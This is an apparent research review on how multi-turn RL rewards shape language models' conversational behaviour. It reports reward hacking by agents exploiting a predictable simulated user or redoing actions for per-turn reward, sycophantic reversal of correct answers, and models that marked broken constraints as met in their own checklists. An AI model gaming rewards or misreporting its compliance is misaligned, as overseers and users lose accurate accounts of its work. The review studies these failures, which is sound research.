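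The researchers then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the user. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable user scored highest after about 600 to 700 training steps, and then its score fell sharply. Its score stayed high with the user it had trained with. The agent trained with the varied user kept a steady or improving score with GPT-4.1 and eventually outscored the other agent.

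A reward model's window can't explain this result, because the reward was computed from the complete final database, which reflects the effects of every turn, and not from the conversation. The score was also accurate for each run, since the agent did get the database right with the user it had trained on. The agent had apparently learned to succeed with one unusually predictable user, and that skill didn't transfer. Making the users more varied helped, whereas including more conversation history in the reward would not have.

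Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from the training user. They give no examples, so this is a plausible guess. Their main training runs also used no KL penalty. If the runs in this comparison didn't use one either, nothing in the reward kept the agent close to its earlier behavior.

### Next-turn rewards against whole-conversation rewards

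Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, made one of the more careful comparisons. They trained a policy to play a teacher, with another model as a student who might prefer discussion to lectures. The teacher couldn't see this preference at the start and had to discover it. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences for training, in three versions:

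- In the first single-turn version, it compared two replies to the same conversation and judged their likely effect on the rest of it.
- In the second, the researchers continued the conversation to the end from each reply, and Gemini Ultra compared the results.
- In the whole-conversation version, it compared two complete conversations, which could differ from the first turn onward.

When all three versions used ordinary reward-model training, the whole-conversation policy won about 60% of comparisons against the first version and 59% against the second, with Flan-T5 XL as the judge. When the larger Gemini Ultra judged, its win rate against the first version was 55% for policies with 770 million parameters and 82% for policies with 3 billion. The researchers' own algorithm, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, did even better, but that comparison changes both the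 algorithm and the feedback.

Surprisingly, the second version did no better than the first, even though its estimates extended to the end of each conversation. Shani and colleagues point out that such estimates go out of date as the policy changes. A reply that worked well when the old policy continued the conversation may not suit the new one. Both single-turn versions also compared only replies that followed the same history, so they couldn't show that a different opening would have led to a better lesson.

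These results support rewards that account for later turns. They don't show where in the lesson the single-turn policies fell behind, because the judges compared whole conversations. The policies were small, and language models played both the student and the judge.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also rewarded a reply for its effect on later turns, by simulating those turns during training. The reward for a reply is an average over simulated continuations:

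MR = E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated later turns)]

R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + rating for engagement

Here λ sets the length penalty, and a language model gives the rating. The simulation runs for only a few turns to limit computation.

One of their examples is close to the wedding speech. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but leaves several details open. One reply guesses the details and gives complete code, and another asks about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. When the reward covered the next two or three turns, the questions scored much higher, because the user's answers led to code that passed its tests.

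The paper's headline gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity are relative to an untrained model, with or without a prompt to ask questions, so they don't measure the benefit of looking ahead. A separate test on document editing measured this by applying the same kind of reward with zero, one, two or three future turns. Looking ahead led to better documents and shorter, more engaging conversations, and looking further ahead generally helped more. This is good evidence for the forward-looking part of the reward, though it comes from one task and one 8-billion-parameter model. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, in contrast, found little benefit from counting more later turns.

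The training also made the policy ask more unnecessary questions. When a policy trained on coding was tested on questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the user study complained that the trained assistant asked for information the participant had already given, so a forward-looking reward evidently doesn't prevent this.

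Later work has mostly refined this approach. *CollabSciReM* (2026), which adapts it to scientific conversations, found that the general collaborative reward favored concise replies, as expected given its length penalty. The paper's own reward also covers scientific rigor, but it did worse than the general reward on one benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter model and in several tests with smaller models.

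Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, compared next-turn and long-run rewards, using GRPO for both. They trained a model on completed negotiations to predict how well a negotiation would end after a given reply, and used its prediction as the reward instead of simulating later turns for every reply. The scores below come from new cases, and each is the value of the final deal, reduced by a tenth for every turn it took after the first.

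| Negotiation | Next-turn reward | Long-run reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The long-run reward did better in five of the six games, but with three training runs each, only the gain on the joint project is clearly larger than the noise. The measure favors quick deals, and policies trained on the long-run reward did finish sooner. Their final deals were also better than the starting policy's in all six games, so speed doesn't explain the whole gain.

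The size of the difference seems to depend on the game. These negotiations produce a score only when they end, so a next-turn reward presumably gives nothing to a reply that keeps the negotiation open. When the only issue is a price, closing quickly may be nearly the best strategy, but in a negotiation over several issues, spending a turn to find out what the other side wants can be worthwhile.

### The nearest evidence on front-loading

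In the user study by Wu and colleagues, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant over at least eight turns and rated the experience every three turns. Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns six and nine, while ratings of the trained model rose.

That pattern fits front-loading, but another result from the study counts against it. Ratings also rose for the untrained model when its instructions told it to ask questions. The model had the same weights, and therefore the same training history, with and without those instructions, so a fixed habit of neglecting later turns can't easily explain the decline. The study also didn't vary which turns earned reward in the model's original training.

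*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) provides evidence about the reward rather than the policy's behavior. Its method learns how much reward to give each turn. In one math-tutoring conversation, the first reply consistently received the highest reward from training step 20 onward. The paper's interpretation is that resolving ambiguity early is important, which is reasonable. Rewarding the first reply most could also encourage the policy to front-load good behavior, but one conversation isn't enough to tell whether later replies got worse.

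A direct test would train two policies on eight-turn conversations with the same reward model, which would read the full history. One policy would earn reward for only the first four turns, and the other for all eight. If only the first policy's replies got worse after turn four, the choice of scored turns would be the likely cause. Moving the cutoff to turn six should then delay the decline until after turn six. Each turn's score should cover only that turn's reply, since a reward that also counted the reply's effects on later turns would give the first policy a reason to keep those turns good.

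Even then, the effect might be small, because good habits from scored turns may carry over to the others. The policy would gain from doing worse in later, unscored turns only if that improved its scored turns, for example by letting it give all its best material at the start.

### Collecting rewards turn by turn

Rewarding each turn separately creates the opposite risk to ending early, because the policy may add turns to collect more reward. *LOGIGEN* shows one way to limit this. Its progress score P measures how close the database is to the correct final version, and each successful action earns the change in that score:

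r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

Suppose a task needs four changes, each worth 0.25. An agent that makes a change, undoes it and makes it again earns 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.25, the same as making it once. If training counted only the gains, the agent would earn an extra 0.25 by undoing and repeating the change.

Zeng and colleagues go further and adjust a turn's advantage only downward. An action that moves the database away from its target, or breaks a rule, lowers the advantage for that turn, even if the run eventually succeeds. An action that makes progress gets no bonus beyond the advantage shared by the whole run. They argue that a bonus could lock the agent into routes that make progress but aren't the best. Without a bonus, the agent also gains nothing by undoing work and redoing it. Agents trained this way learned faster and completed more tasks than agents trained with ordinary GRPO. The improvement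 in training reward was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 32-billion-parameter one.

*CollabBench* (2026) gives bonuses at each step because, it argues, a reward for the whole task is too sparse to teach collaboration. It adds a reward for communicating with a partner and a judge's rating of qualities such as helpfulness and empathy. An agent could collect the communication reward by sending needless messages, but a separate reward for finishing the task efficiently discourages this. Which behavior wins out depends on how the rewards are weighted.

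## Is the reward why models drop early constraints and contradict earlier answers?

Nobody has shown that the reward causes these failures. Several benchmarks from 2026 found that finished models often break constraints from earlier in a conversation, but none varied the training reward, so they can only narrow down the causes. Some of the evidence on reversed answers does bear on the effects of preference training. In those tests, though, the earlier answer is usually only one turn back, so even a reward model with a short window would have it as input.

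### How common the failures are

In *SEQUOR*, a simulated user asks 50 questions in a row, and the model has to keep following requirements such as "Don't use any pronouns." The requirements come from real chats. The researchers removed those that models satisfy without being told and those that judges couldn't agree on. They ran 11 models through 1,400 conversations.

When the user set a single constraint in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 11%, seems to describe the best case. The drop was 38% with three constraints from the start, and 63% with three constraints added one at a time. The judge wrongly rejected about 12% of compliant answers, so the accuracy levels are probably somewhat too low. But it scored each turn separately, so this error shouldn't grow over a conversation.

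Some of the decline could come from earlier text that no longer fit in a model's context. One set of conversations avoids this problem, because every active constraint came from at most 15 turns back. Accuracy still fell by 27%, although part of that may be because more constraints were active later on.

Users also reveal constraints without stating them as instructions. In one task from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the user mentions early on that the couch is covered in cat hair. More than 40 turns later, the user asks for flowers to keep at home, and a model that overlooks the cat may recommend lilies, which are toxic to cats. The benchmark has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly for difficulty, so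 this figure doesn't estimate how often models miss requirements in ordinary conversations.

Grok 4.5 retained the detail about the cat and identified lilies as toxic, but it recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats. It may have lacked information about their toxicity. Ye and colleagues attribute its errors on such tasks partly to missing knowledge and partly to inconsistent use of constraints it had recognized.

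### Does distance from the constraint matter?

If short-window rewards had taught models to neglect early turns, compliance should fall once a constraint is far enough back. *SEQUOR* offers some support for this with two test sets in which the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. After each replacement, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then fell again, often faster than it had at the start. Models can therefore still follow a new constraint late in a long conversation. The averages can't show whether compliance drops at the edge of the reward model's window, because sharp drops at different distances in 11 models would average out to a gradual decline.

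Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, looked for the same decline and found none. They tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three format constraints that a program could check. Models satisfied constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response. With each extra turn, the share of models that solved a task rose by an estimated 0.53 percentage points (standard error 0.46). Even at the low end of the 95% interval, the share would fall by about 0.4 points per turn, or roughly 2 points between the shortest conversations and the longest.

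Distance had no detectable effect within ten turns. Xu and colleagues couldn't fully separate distance from conversation length, because the two are equal for the first constraint in each task. But they also found no consistent decline when they looked only at constraints stated after the first turn.

The number of constraints mattered much more. Models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint and 12.5% of those with three. In one conversation, the user asks in the first turn for an explanation after every quoted word. In the third turn, the user asks for each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the older rule in its final poem but broke the newer one by following a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light."

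The two benchmarks disagree about distances of five to ten turns, possibly because they build the conversation history differently. In *SEQUOR*, each model continues from its own earlier replies, so once it breaks a constraint, its context contains an example of breaking it. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same earlier replies, written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. In the printed poem conversation, those replies follow the rules, so a model could copy the pattern. Xu and colleagues also discarded any task that the model writing the history couldn't solve in eight attempts, which may have removed conversations where distance did the most damage. Running the *SEQUOR* conversations with a fixed history that follows the constraints would test the first explanation.

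Models followed a constraint from turn one of a ten-turn conversation as often as a recent one, even though turn one lies well outside a four-turn window. This is evidence against the reward having a strong and widespread effect. But format constraints may be the least likely to show the harm. Xu and colleagues note that benchmarks of this type also serve as training signals, and a program that checks a word count applies the constraint exactly, however far back the user stated it. Their analysis of distance doesn't cover constraints that need a judge, such as tone or audience.

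### Restating a constraint while breaking it

A model can break a constraint because it has lost track of it, or break it while still remembering it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, built the benchmark DriftBench to distinguish the two cases. Each of its 38 briefs describes a research project, with an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. One brief asks whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the size of measles outbreaks. Its constraints include measuring hesitancy with a single survey and excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

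Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions:

- *Single-shot*: the model writes one proposal and the conversation ends.
- *Neutral*: after the first proposal, the user says only "Continue" for four turns and then asks for a final version.
- *Pressure*: the four middle turns ask for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story.
- *Checkpointed*: the same pressure, with two added turns in which the model reviews the brief.

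In every condition, the system prompt told the model to prioritize the brief and refuse any refinement that would break a hard constraint. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. The answer never entered the main conversation, so it couldn't serve as a reminder.

A judge scored each final proposal from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully respects every hard constraint, and a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously. The *knows-but-violates rate* is the share of runs that score below 4 even though the last restatement was at least 80% accurate.

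| Model | "Continue" turns, Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6% | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not scored | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

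The models restated the briefs almost perfectly. An output limit cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements, so its 6.6% is probably too low. When Kruthof reran them without that limit, every pressure run passed the 80% mark. The rate under pressure is therefore the share of proposals that did not fully comply.

A model that restated the brief correctly "knows" the constraint only in the sense that it could retrieve it. The brief stayed in the conversation, which never filled more than 6.3% of a model's context window, so restating it only required copying. The model may still have given the constraint little weight while writing the proposal.

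"Violates" can be too strong a word, since 91% of these cases scored 3 with Opus 4.6 as judge, which means a stretch rather than a clear breach. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower on average, which moved many of them from 4 to 3 and raised every model's violation rate. The two judges agreed closely on how far pressure lowered adherence, so that comparison is more reliable than any single violation rate.

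Human raters found clear breaches that the judge had missed. They marked at least one outright violation in 15 of 41 pressure proposals, against 2 of 26 single-shot ones. The judge may have missed some of these breaches because it read the closing checklist in which each model reports whether it met the constraints, which the raters did not see. In 282 cases, a judge found that one of the five commercial models had stretched or broken a constraint. The model listed the constraint in its checklist in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223 and never marked it as broken. A reward model that doesn't compare the proposal with the brief would probably reward such a checklist.

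The error in Kruthof's worked example was probably a copying slip repeated in each new draft, rather than a trade-off between the brief and the user's demands. In its first proposal for the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the minimum population at 1,000 instead of 10,000. It kept that number through all six turns and marked the constraint as met, although it restated the correct figure after turn five. The error came before the user applied any pressure, and none of the later requests gave a reason to prefer 1,000.

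### Extra turns or extra demands?

Pooled over all seven models, 33% of single-shot proposals fell short of full compliance, compared with 31% after four neutral rounds of "Continue" and 53% after four rounds of demands. Adding turns without pressure therefore made no overall difference. The single-shot rate was already more than half the rate under pressure, so a high knows-but-violates rate isn't by itself a sign of drift. In a small follow-up on coding tasks, Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 runs under pressure and in 19 of 20 single-shot runs.

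"Continue" isn't a perfect control, since it invites the model to elaborate. Human raters found violations in 3 of 14 neutral proposals, which put them between the other two conditions, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

The timing of the violations is more useful for judging whether the reward is responsible. Kruthof had the judge rescore each turn for two of the models. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed under pressure. Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate was 42% at turn one, rose to 79% at turn two, when the first demand arrived, and reached 87% by turn five. A four-turn window would still include the brief at turn two, so a window of that length can't explain the jump. If the reward caused it, the reward model would have to have scored the last turn alone, or received the brief and made little use of it.

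Reminders helped only some models. In the checkpointed condition, the rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama-3.3-70B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 100% to 55% among proposals that its output limit didn't cut off. Kruthof also tried a second model that checked for broken constraints and listed them in a warning before the next turn. Only Flash-Lite improved detectably, from 76% to 50%. If a policy had learned to neglect only text outside a window, bringing the constraint back into recent turns should have helped, so distance doesn't seem to be the problem, at least for Llama-3.3-70B.

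The kinds of constraint that failed suggest a conflict between instructions. Under pressure, models failed 26% of checks on resource limits, such as budgets, but only 4% of checks on prohibitions. Adding a component at the user's request costs money, while few of the demands push a model toward a banned method. This evidence is weak because only seven constraints were resource limits and a statistical test didn't confirm that pressure affects some types more than others.

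### Reversing an answer when the user objects

Researchers have mostly measured contradiction by having a user object to a model's earlier answer. Giving in is usually called *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user asks how long a homemade sauce keeps, the model correctly answers "four days," and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." A sycophantic model then changes its answer.

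*Not One Belief* (2026) found that models abandoned correct answers when users objected without offering a new answer. Objecting to a wrong answer didn't correct it, and neither did asking the question again. If objections made models reconsider the facts, some wrong answers should have improved, so the models were probably responding to the objection itself.

Preference training seems to make reversals more common, although the evidence on where in training they begin is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work, including SYCON Bench, a benchmark that counts how many turns of pressure a model withstands and how often it changes sides. Across 17 models, alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training increased resistance. But an early study found sycophancy in models that had received no alignment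 training, and a later test on OpenAI's base models didn't reproduce that result.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-reward replies, which can happen even if agreement doesn't score better on average. Suppose a policy gives in to an objection in 20 of 100 sampled replies, and 4 of the 10 highest-scoring replies give in. Training that favors those ten pushes the rate from 20% toward 40%, even if most of the other 16 replies that give in score badly.

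The paper traces this excess to the preference data. People who compare replies sometimes choose the one that agrees with the user, and a reward model learns that preference from them. An analysis of HH-RLHF, the human preference dataset that Dou and colleagues used, found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. A reward model with this preference can reward a reversal even when it reads the whole conversation. The correct answer, the user's objection and the reversal are all in the last three messages, so showing the model earlier messages wouldn't help.

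Preference training can make a model more likely to abandon correct answers even without training it on examples of such reversals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer under pressure. When the preferred replies in DPO training came from a sycophantic model, the trained model became more sycophantic too, even though the training data contained no overt cases of a model giving in and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. DPO also uses no separate reward model during training. An increase in reversals after preference training is therefore poor evidence that a reward model read too little of the conversation.

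A short window could still make reversals worse when the evidence against the user's claim falls outside it, a case none of these studies tested. Suppose the user pastes a product label that lists peanuts at turn two, then insists at turn twelve that the product is nut-free. A reward model that can't read the label has less evidence for penalizing a reply that agrees. An experiment could vary how far back the decisive evidence appears and compare reward models that can read it with ones that can't.

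These studies also don't count unprompted contradictions, such as a model giving one figure at turn three and another at turn thirty. The few relevant examples show the opposite error, in which the model stayed consistent with its own earlier text when it should have followed the user. Ye and colleagues describe Gemini 3.1 Pro reporting an old price after the user had revised it several times, apparently because the model's earlier replies still contained the old value. Flash-Lite kept repeating its mistaken population limit.

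### Favoring the latest request, or a reward that missed the early ones?

DriftBench counts against simple forgetting, but several other explanations remain. The table sets out what each would predict for a finished model.

| Explanation | Restates the constraint | After "Continue" turns | After a demand at turn two | After a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | More violations | No special effect | Fewer violations |
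| Reward with a four-turn window | Yes | More violations once the constraint leaves the window | No jump | Fewer violations |
| Reward that reads everything but uses little of it | Yes | Little change | More violations | Fewer, if the reminder is recent |
| Eagerness to please | Yes | Little change | More violations | Little change |
| Conflicting instructions | Yes | Little change | More violations | Fewer, if it settles which instruction comes first |
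| DriftBench results | Yes | Little change overall | More violations for Flash-Lite, none for GPT-5.4 | Fewer for some models |

The four-turn window fits the results worst, though its effect would be hard to see in only six turns. The bottom row doesn't distinguish between the other explanations that allow for correct restatement. Indifference also fits, and because it leaves each model's earlier habits unchanged, it could help explain why the models differ so much.

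Kruthof argues that eagerness to please the latest turn can't be the only cause, because the same prompts produced rates from 8% to 93%. That follows only if all models are equally eager, and there is no reason to expect that. Models differ in how readily they reverse a correct answer, so they probably also differ in how readily they overbuild a proposal when a user asks for more. The type of request also made a difference. At the same sampling temperature, Flash-Lite's rate was 83% when the user asked for novelty and 50% when the user asked for rigor. Kruthof lists adaptation to the latest turn among the paper's limitations and leaves the mechanism open.

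Eagerness to please doesn't easily explain the results in *SEQUOR*. Its users mostly ask new questions that don't conflict with the constraint, yet compliance declines, and it recovers when the user sets a new constraint. A reward that missed early turns could explain this pattern, and so could a model that uses distant text less reliably.

Eagerness to please may itself result from a reward that makes little use of early turns. If the score depends mostly on how well a reply answers the last message, training favors policies that prioritize that message. Dou and colleagues' laptop example hints at this, since the unsuitable laptops scored lower when the user's latest message repeated what the laptop was for. But a reward model that weighs the whole conversation could produce a policy that behaves the same way, if it learned from people who like to get what they just asked for.

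A developer could look for the difference in the reward model without training another policy. DriftBench's released transcripts contain many proposals for the same brief, some fully compliant and some overbuilt. The developer could use the reward model to score pairs of these proposals twice, once with the full conversation and once with the brief removed. If the reward model preferred the overbuilt proposal only when the brief was missing, giving it the brief during training should help. If it preferred that proposal both times, it might be ignoring the brief or giving more weight to the latest request. Replacing the brief with one that the overbuilt proposal satisfies would help distinguish these cases, because the scores would barely change if the reward model ignored the brief.

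## Could limits of the underlying model explain the same failures?

Limits of the underlying model could explain many dropped constraints and some of the restating and re-asking. They explain reversed answers poorly, and they don't explain why a model would behave better in the turns a developer happened to score.

Language models may handle long or messy conversations badly whatever reward they received in training. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the conversation history but keep the model the same, so any systematic difference in the results must come from the history. Such experiments can show what triggers a failure, but not how the model became sensitive to it. Pretraining, supervised examples and a reward that missed early turns could all cause the same weakness.

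### When a task arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems, and split each into short pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers before learning about the melting will probably give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

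When an instruction was split across several messages, 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when it came in one message. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list. Conversation length can't be the main cause either, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the instruction came in two pieces. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could look things up.

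Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

Early guesses seem to be a large part of the problem. On code and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first full answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models may wait longer on some problems than on others, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that answering early caused the lower scores. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, as if the model had added each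 new requirement on top of its old guesses.

In a further test, the user repeated every piece of the task in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this reminder, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when it received only the bulleted list. In the last two cases, the final message contained the whole task, so the remaining loss of 14 points must come from the earlier exchange.

The summary task provides some evidence against a short reward window as the cause. The user added documents at every turn, and the models had to cite them. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 8% each to those from turns two and three, but documents from the first turn were cited more than those from the middle turns. If training had taught the models to neglect everything outside a window of recent turns, they should have cited documents from the first turn no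 more often than those from the second.

### Length, or the model's own mistakes?

A long conversation contains more text and usually more of the model's errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two with a simple task. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

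Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. Some decline in error-free runs is inevitable. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, half of its runs contain an error after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

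To find out why, the researchers changed the model's earlier answers in the history. When all of those answers were correct, any remaining decline between the first turn and turn 100 had to come from the length of the history. When they put in wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, and it dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model's own errors make further errors more likely.

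Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still self-conditioned, making more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering avoided this, keeping the same accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in their context and more likely to get the task right. Or the models may have started fresh at each turn, because the chat history leaves out their earlier reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers deleted older turns, so the second reason is plausible on its own. If the first is correct, though, self-conditioning depends partly on the reward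 and isn't a fixed limit of the model.

Compliance declined in *SEQUOR*, where models continued from their own replies, but not in *COMPLEXIF*, where they didn't. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to copy failures from its earlier replies, could explain the difference. It also fits the recovery in *SEQUOR* after each new constraint, because the earlier replies contained no attempts at that constraint, and so no failures to copy.

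*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested longer conversations with more to keep track of. In each 100-turn conversation, a user reported changes to something such as a budget or a warehouse's stock and asked a question every turn. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered about 60% of the questions correctly in the first five turns, but about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell like this even in conversations where the questions never got harder. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% when a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state.

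The summary at once shortens the input, removes the model's earlier replies and does all the tracking of past turns for the model. The experiment therefore shows that the models could answer such questions at turn 100, but it doesn't show which part of the history stopped them. These models are also small or old by current standards, and larger ones might not collapse so quickly.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

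In a separate experiment on 48 of the split math problems, Şenol removed the model's replies and kept the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems this way and 69% with its replies included. The 90% is close to the 88% that Laban and colleagues measured for the same model on complete math problems, though the two studies used different selections of problems. Mistral-7B rose from 6% to 35%. With its own replies in the history, its final reply still tended to state that more information was needed, even though the user had already provided everything. Llama-4 Scout's gain, from 85% to 96%, was not statistically significant.

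*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested how earlier replies affect later ones in real chats. When the history contained full replies, models sometimes rehashed them instead of answering the latest message. When the researchers replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the new replies were about 25% shorter and often better. A judge also found that GPT-5.2 carried over something harmful from an earlier reply in 14% of turns. In one case, a user asked for plotting code that used one method, then asked to switch to another. The new code kept a setting that belonged to the first method.

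The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the failure disappeared in every flagged case they tested. The test's design partly accounts for this result, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its history.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* by scoring the final answers. They replayed almost 3,000 of the split-task conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged." The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a seventh of the average gap of about 0.19 between complete and split instructions. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the original length, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

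The average change was small, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.22 for calling software functions but fell by 0.13 for writing code, probably because earlier drafts of a program are often useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. The word "Acknowledged" may also have lowered scores, since a model could copy it instead of giving a full answer. Şenol's version had no placeholder, which could help explain its larger gains.

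Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had lowered the score. In 64% of them, at least one replacement helped. It made almost no difference how far back the replaced reply was. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs, so some of the improvements were probably due to chance.

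Newer models still have the weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.14 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.16 when the instructions came in pieces, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4o.

### Has the model misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models remain capable of the task but misjudge what the user wants. They split a model's performance into two parts:

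P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intention) · P(intention | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might have meant. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks it understands but understands only 60% of split conversations. If it always fails the rest, it will solve 54% overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may take a user's short follow-up as approval of its earlier guess when the user meant to correct it.

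Their remedy is a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 on complete instructions, 48.5 on split ones, and 72.6 when the split ones were rewritten. Rewriting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9, while a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised it only to 56.5, and a summary of the conversation only to 54.7. The small gains from retrieval and summaries are evidence against the explanation that the model simply forgets earlier turns.

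The result with rewritten requests is much weaker evidence for misread intentions, because the rewriting also gathers the whole task into one message and removes the earlier replies. Both changes help without any insight into the user. In tests by Laban and colleagues on the same four types of task, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 when it received the pieces as a plain list, which was better than its score with the rewritten requests.

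Liu and colleagues argue that better training can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user means. Real users do leave things out, but in these tests the user had revealed every piece of the information by the end. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training closed most or all of the gap on math problems. Liu and colleagues also cite a performance loss of about 60% in every model as a sign of a shared limit, but they seem to have misread the earlier results, in which models *kept* 50–66% of their performance.

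They attribute early guessing to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies, though they don't test this. A next-turn reward could have the same effect. Models may therefore get lost in conversation partly because their developers rewarded them for answering too soon.

### Which of the four behaviors fit?

| Weakness | Dropping early constraints | Contradicting earlier answers | Restating or re-asking | Behaving well only in scored turns |
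|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping early guesses | Yes, if a constraint conflicts with the guess | No, it makes answers too consistent | Restating only | No |
| Trouble with length | Yes | Yes, if the model loses track of a fact | Yes, if it loses track of an earlier answer | No, but later turns get worse |
| Self-conditioning | Yes, after the first violation | Mostly no | Yes, once the habit has started | No, but later turns get worse |
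| Misread intentions | Yes | Only if the model mistakes a remark for a correction | Restating only | No |

Some of these entries are inferences, because the experiments mostly scored final answers and didn't count each behavior. For instance, none counted how often a model contradicted itself without prompting, though a model that lost track of the stock in Şenol's long conversations could easily have given two incompatible figures.

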